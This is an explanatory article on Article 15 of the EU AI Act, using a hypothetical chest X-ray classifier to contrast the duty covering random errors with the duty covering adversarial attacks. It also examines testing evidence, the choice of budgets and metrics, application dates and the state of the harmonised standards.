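An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to choose perturbations at random. The noise-trained ResNet-18 withstands 99.12% of random perturbations within 8/255, but for every test image it classifies correctly, AutoAttack finds a perturbation within the same bound that causes an error.

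## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: separate duties for errors and attacks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will soon require "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. How often a classifier in one of these systems may fail will therefore be partly a legal question. The article covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs.

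### Paragraphs 4 and 5

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains these two duties:

- Under paragraph 4, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.
- Under paragraph 5, a system must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, meaning "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

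*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. This fits the wording well, since only paragraph 5 involves an attacker.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 correspond only loosely to noise tests and attack tests. Random noise is only one of the many errors that paragraph 4 covers, and a noise test can't show how a system performs when a cable breaks or an operator is careless. Paragraph 5 also covers attacks that don't perturb an input, such as tampering with the training data or extracting confidential information.

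Nolte and colleagues also find several ambiguities. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires it to be "resilient". The first phrase could be stricter, because it requires as much resilience as is achievable, or more lenient, because it requires no more than that. Paragraph 5 can't require image classifiers to resist every attack. Even the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench's table can be attacked successfully on a fifth of the images it labels correctly, and the paragraph also requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

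Another ambiguity is that the duties apply to systems, while most robustness research tests models. A system also includes the software around the model and perhaps a person who checks the answers. Paragraph 1 requires a system to perform "consistently" throughout its life, which could mean that its error rate must not rise over the years, or that it must not differ much between the places where people use it. Paragraph 5 lists "model flaws" alongside attacks but does not define the term, although a flaw can cause errors without an attack.

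### A classifier for chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells software for flagging chest X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung. Each X-ray has 1,024 × 1,024 greyscale pixels.

Some of the errors covered by paragraph 4 are random noise. An X-ray image is grainy because the number of photons that reach each part of the detector varies by chance. If N photons arrive on average, the count typically varies by about √N, which is 1% of 10,000 photons but 5% of 400. Relative to the signal, the noise is strongest where the body blocks most of the beam, for example behind the heart. A test that adds equal noise to every pixel could be too harsh in the lungs and too mild behind the heart.

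A new X-ray machine, an example that Nolte and colleagues use, may change the contrast of every image in the same way, so the errors don't average out over many patients. A noise test on images from the old machine would give little warning of these errors.

People and other systems can also introduce errors. An operator may attach an X-ray to the wrong patient's record, so the hospital can misdiagnose the patient even if the classifier reads the image correctly. If the software keeps learning from the reports of radiologists who have seen its answers, it may be trained on its own mistakes. Paragraph 4 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. It also allows backups and fail-safe plans, so the company could send images that fail a quality check straight to a radiologist. None of this would change the probability that the classifier fails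 on a noisy image.

For paragraph 5, suppose an intruder in the hospital's network alters a stored X-ray so that the classifier misses a collapsed lung. An attack test can show whether a small change would be enough. The company could also have the X-ray machine digitally sign every file, and reject any file that no longer matches its signature. The system might then resist this attack even if the classifier has no robust accuracy. But a classifier that withstands every perturbation in the ball offers no protection if the intruder replaces the whole image with a healthy patient's.

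A clinic that alters its own X-rays to justify more treatment is harder to classify under Article 15. It has a motive and easy access to the files, but it is an authorised user, and paragraph 5 mentions only unauthorised third parties.

### Evidence for each duty

The table shows three kinds of evidence about the X-ray classifier. The noise test adds random noise once to each of 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays that the classifier labels correctly, and the classifier makes no errors on the noisy copies.

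| Evidence | Errors and faults (paragraph 4) | Attacks (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test without errors | The average failure rate is below 0.1% for this noise, at 95% confidence | Almost none |
| Attack test | A success shows that an error exists but not how often noise would cause it | A success proves a weakness in the model, while a failure shows only that this attack didn't work |
| Certificate | No disturbance that stays inside the ball can change the answer | No perturbation inside the ball can change the answer, but other attacks may |

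A certificate may not serve both duties, because its ball may be too small to contain ordinary noise. Independent noise of 1% per pixel has a Euclidean length of about 10 on an image of this size, so a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 1.0 covers almost none of the noisy images the machine would produce. The random draws behind a smoothing certificate may be more useful for paragraph 4 than the radius, because they also test the underlying classifier in Gaussian noise.

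### Choices that the text leaves open

Article 15 does not specify a norm, perturbation budget, noise distribution or failure rate. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which leaves others to specify these details.

Existing conventions are a poor substitute because the usual budget of 8/255 comes from research on ordinary photographs. Digital X-rays often have 4,096 grey levels instead of 256, so 8/255 of their range is about 128 levels. If a radiologist stretches 1,000 of those levels over the full brightness range of the screen, a shift of 128 levels covers about an eighth of that range, which is large enough to see.

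A tolerated failure rate also needs to be stated for a specific population. Suppose 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, and noise causes errors on 0.1% of all X-rays. If every error is a missed collapsed lung, noise alone makes the software miss 5% of the collapsed lungs it is meant to find.

The choice of accuracy metric, which Nolte and colleagues also discuss, can make a robustness score meaningless. Software that always answers "no collapsed lung" is right on 98% of these X-rays. No noise or attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 98% for any norm and budget. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but a provider could declare only this 98% unless someone also demands the share of collapsed lungs that the software finds.

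*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand, and where it operates. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of the Act itself, since a perturbation limit chosen for X-rays would make no sense for software that ranks job applications. But if nobody sets the numbers for each use, a provider can choose a test that its product will pass.

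### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

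The X-ray software would probably fall under the later date. The EU's medical device regulations are listed in Section A of Annex I, and AI covered by them is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device regulations alone, but that the Omnibus deal didn't allow this.

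The device regulations may still displace part of Article 15. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the product laws in Section A already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), it would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. Seven months later, the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

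If the company lawfully sells the first unit of its software before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns its classifier to resist attacks may bring the whole product under the new rules.

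Some products will have a second route to meeting the cybersecurity duty. If a high-risk system meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, that law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeats this rule. The X-ray company can't use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

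### Standards for the tests

The missing numbers could come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised. A high-risk system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

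Standards work on attacks is further along than standards work on errors. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, supports paragraph 5. The German standards institute's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't specify a norm or a size, and it doesn't require an attacker. An X-ray that the software misreads because of ordinary noise would therefore qualify, although a note adds that attackers craft or select such inputs carefully. Read literally, the definition blurs the distinction between errors in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

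The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, but not to guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The clauses on adversarial testing take up less than two pages and the acceptance criteria less than one, which is too little room for separate budgets and pass marks for every kind of high-risk system. Providers will therefore probably still have to choose and justify many of the settings.

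The name of the future standard for paragraph 4 has changed. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives interim advice on robustness and cites the planned standard prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for that number still has this title, but its abstract describes a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page calls it "Transparency". A separate DIN entry for Part 5, "Robustness", gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The committee seems to have split off robustness as a new project, starting less than two years before the duty applies to medical devices.

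The first versions may also contain known problems. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote when the consultation has a positive result. They will then address comments from the consultation only in the next version. If a reviewer has objected to the cybersecurity draft's definition of adversarial examples, the published standard could still contain that definition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

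Two international documents address the tests more directly. BSI's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022) covers formal methods, which include verifiers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a later draft in the same series, covers statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of a network's inputs and complement other assessments. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15, so an X-ray company that used them today would still have to defend its own choice of noise, budget and tolerance.
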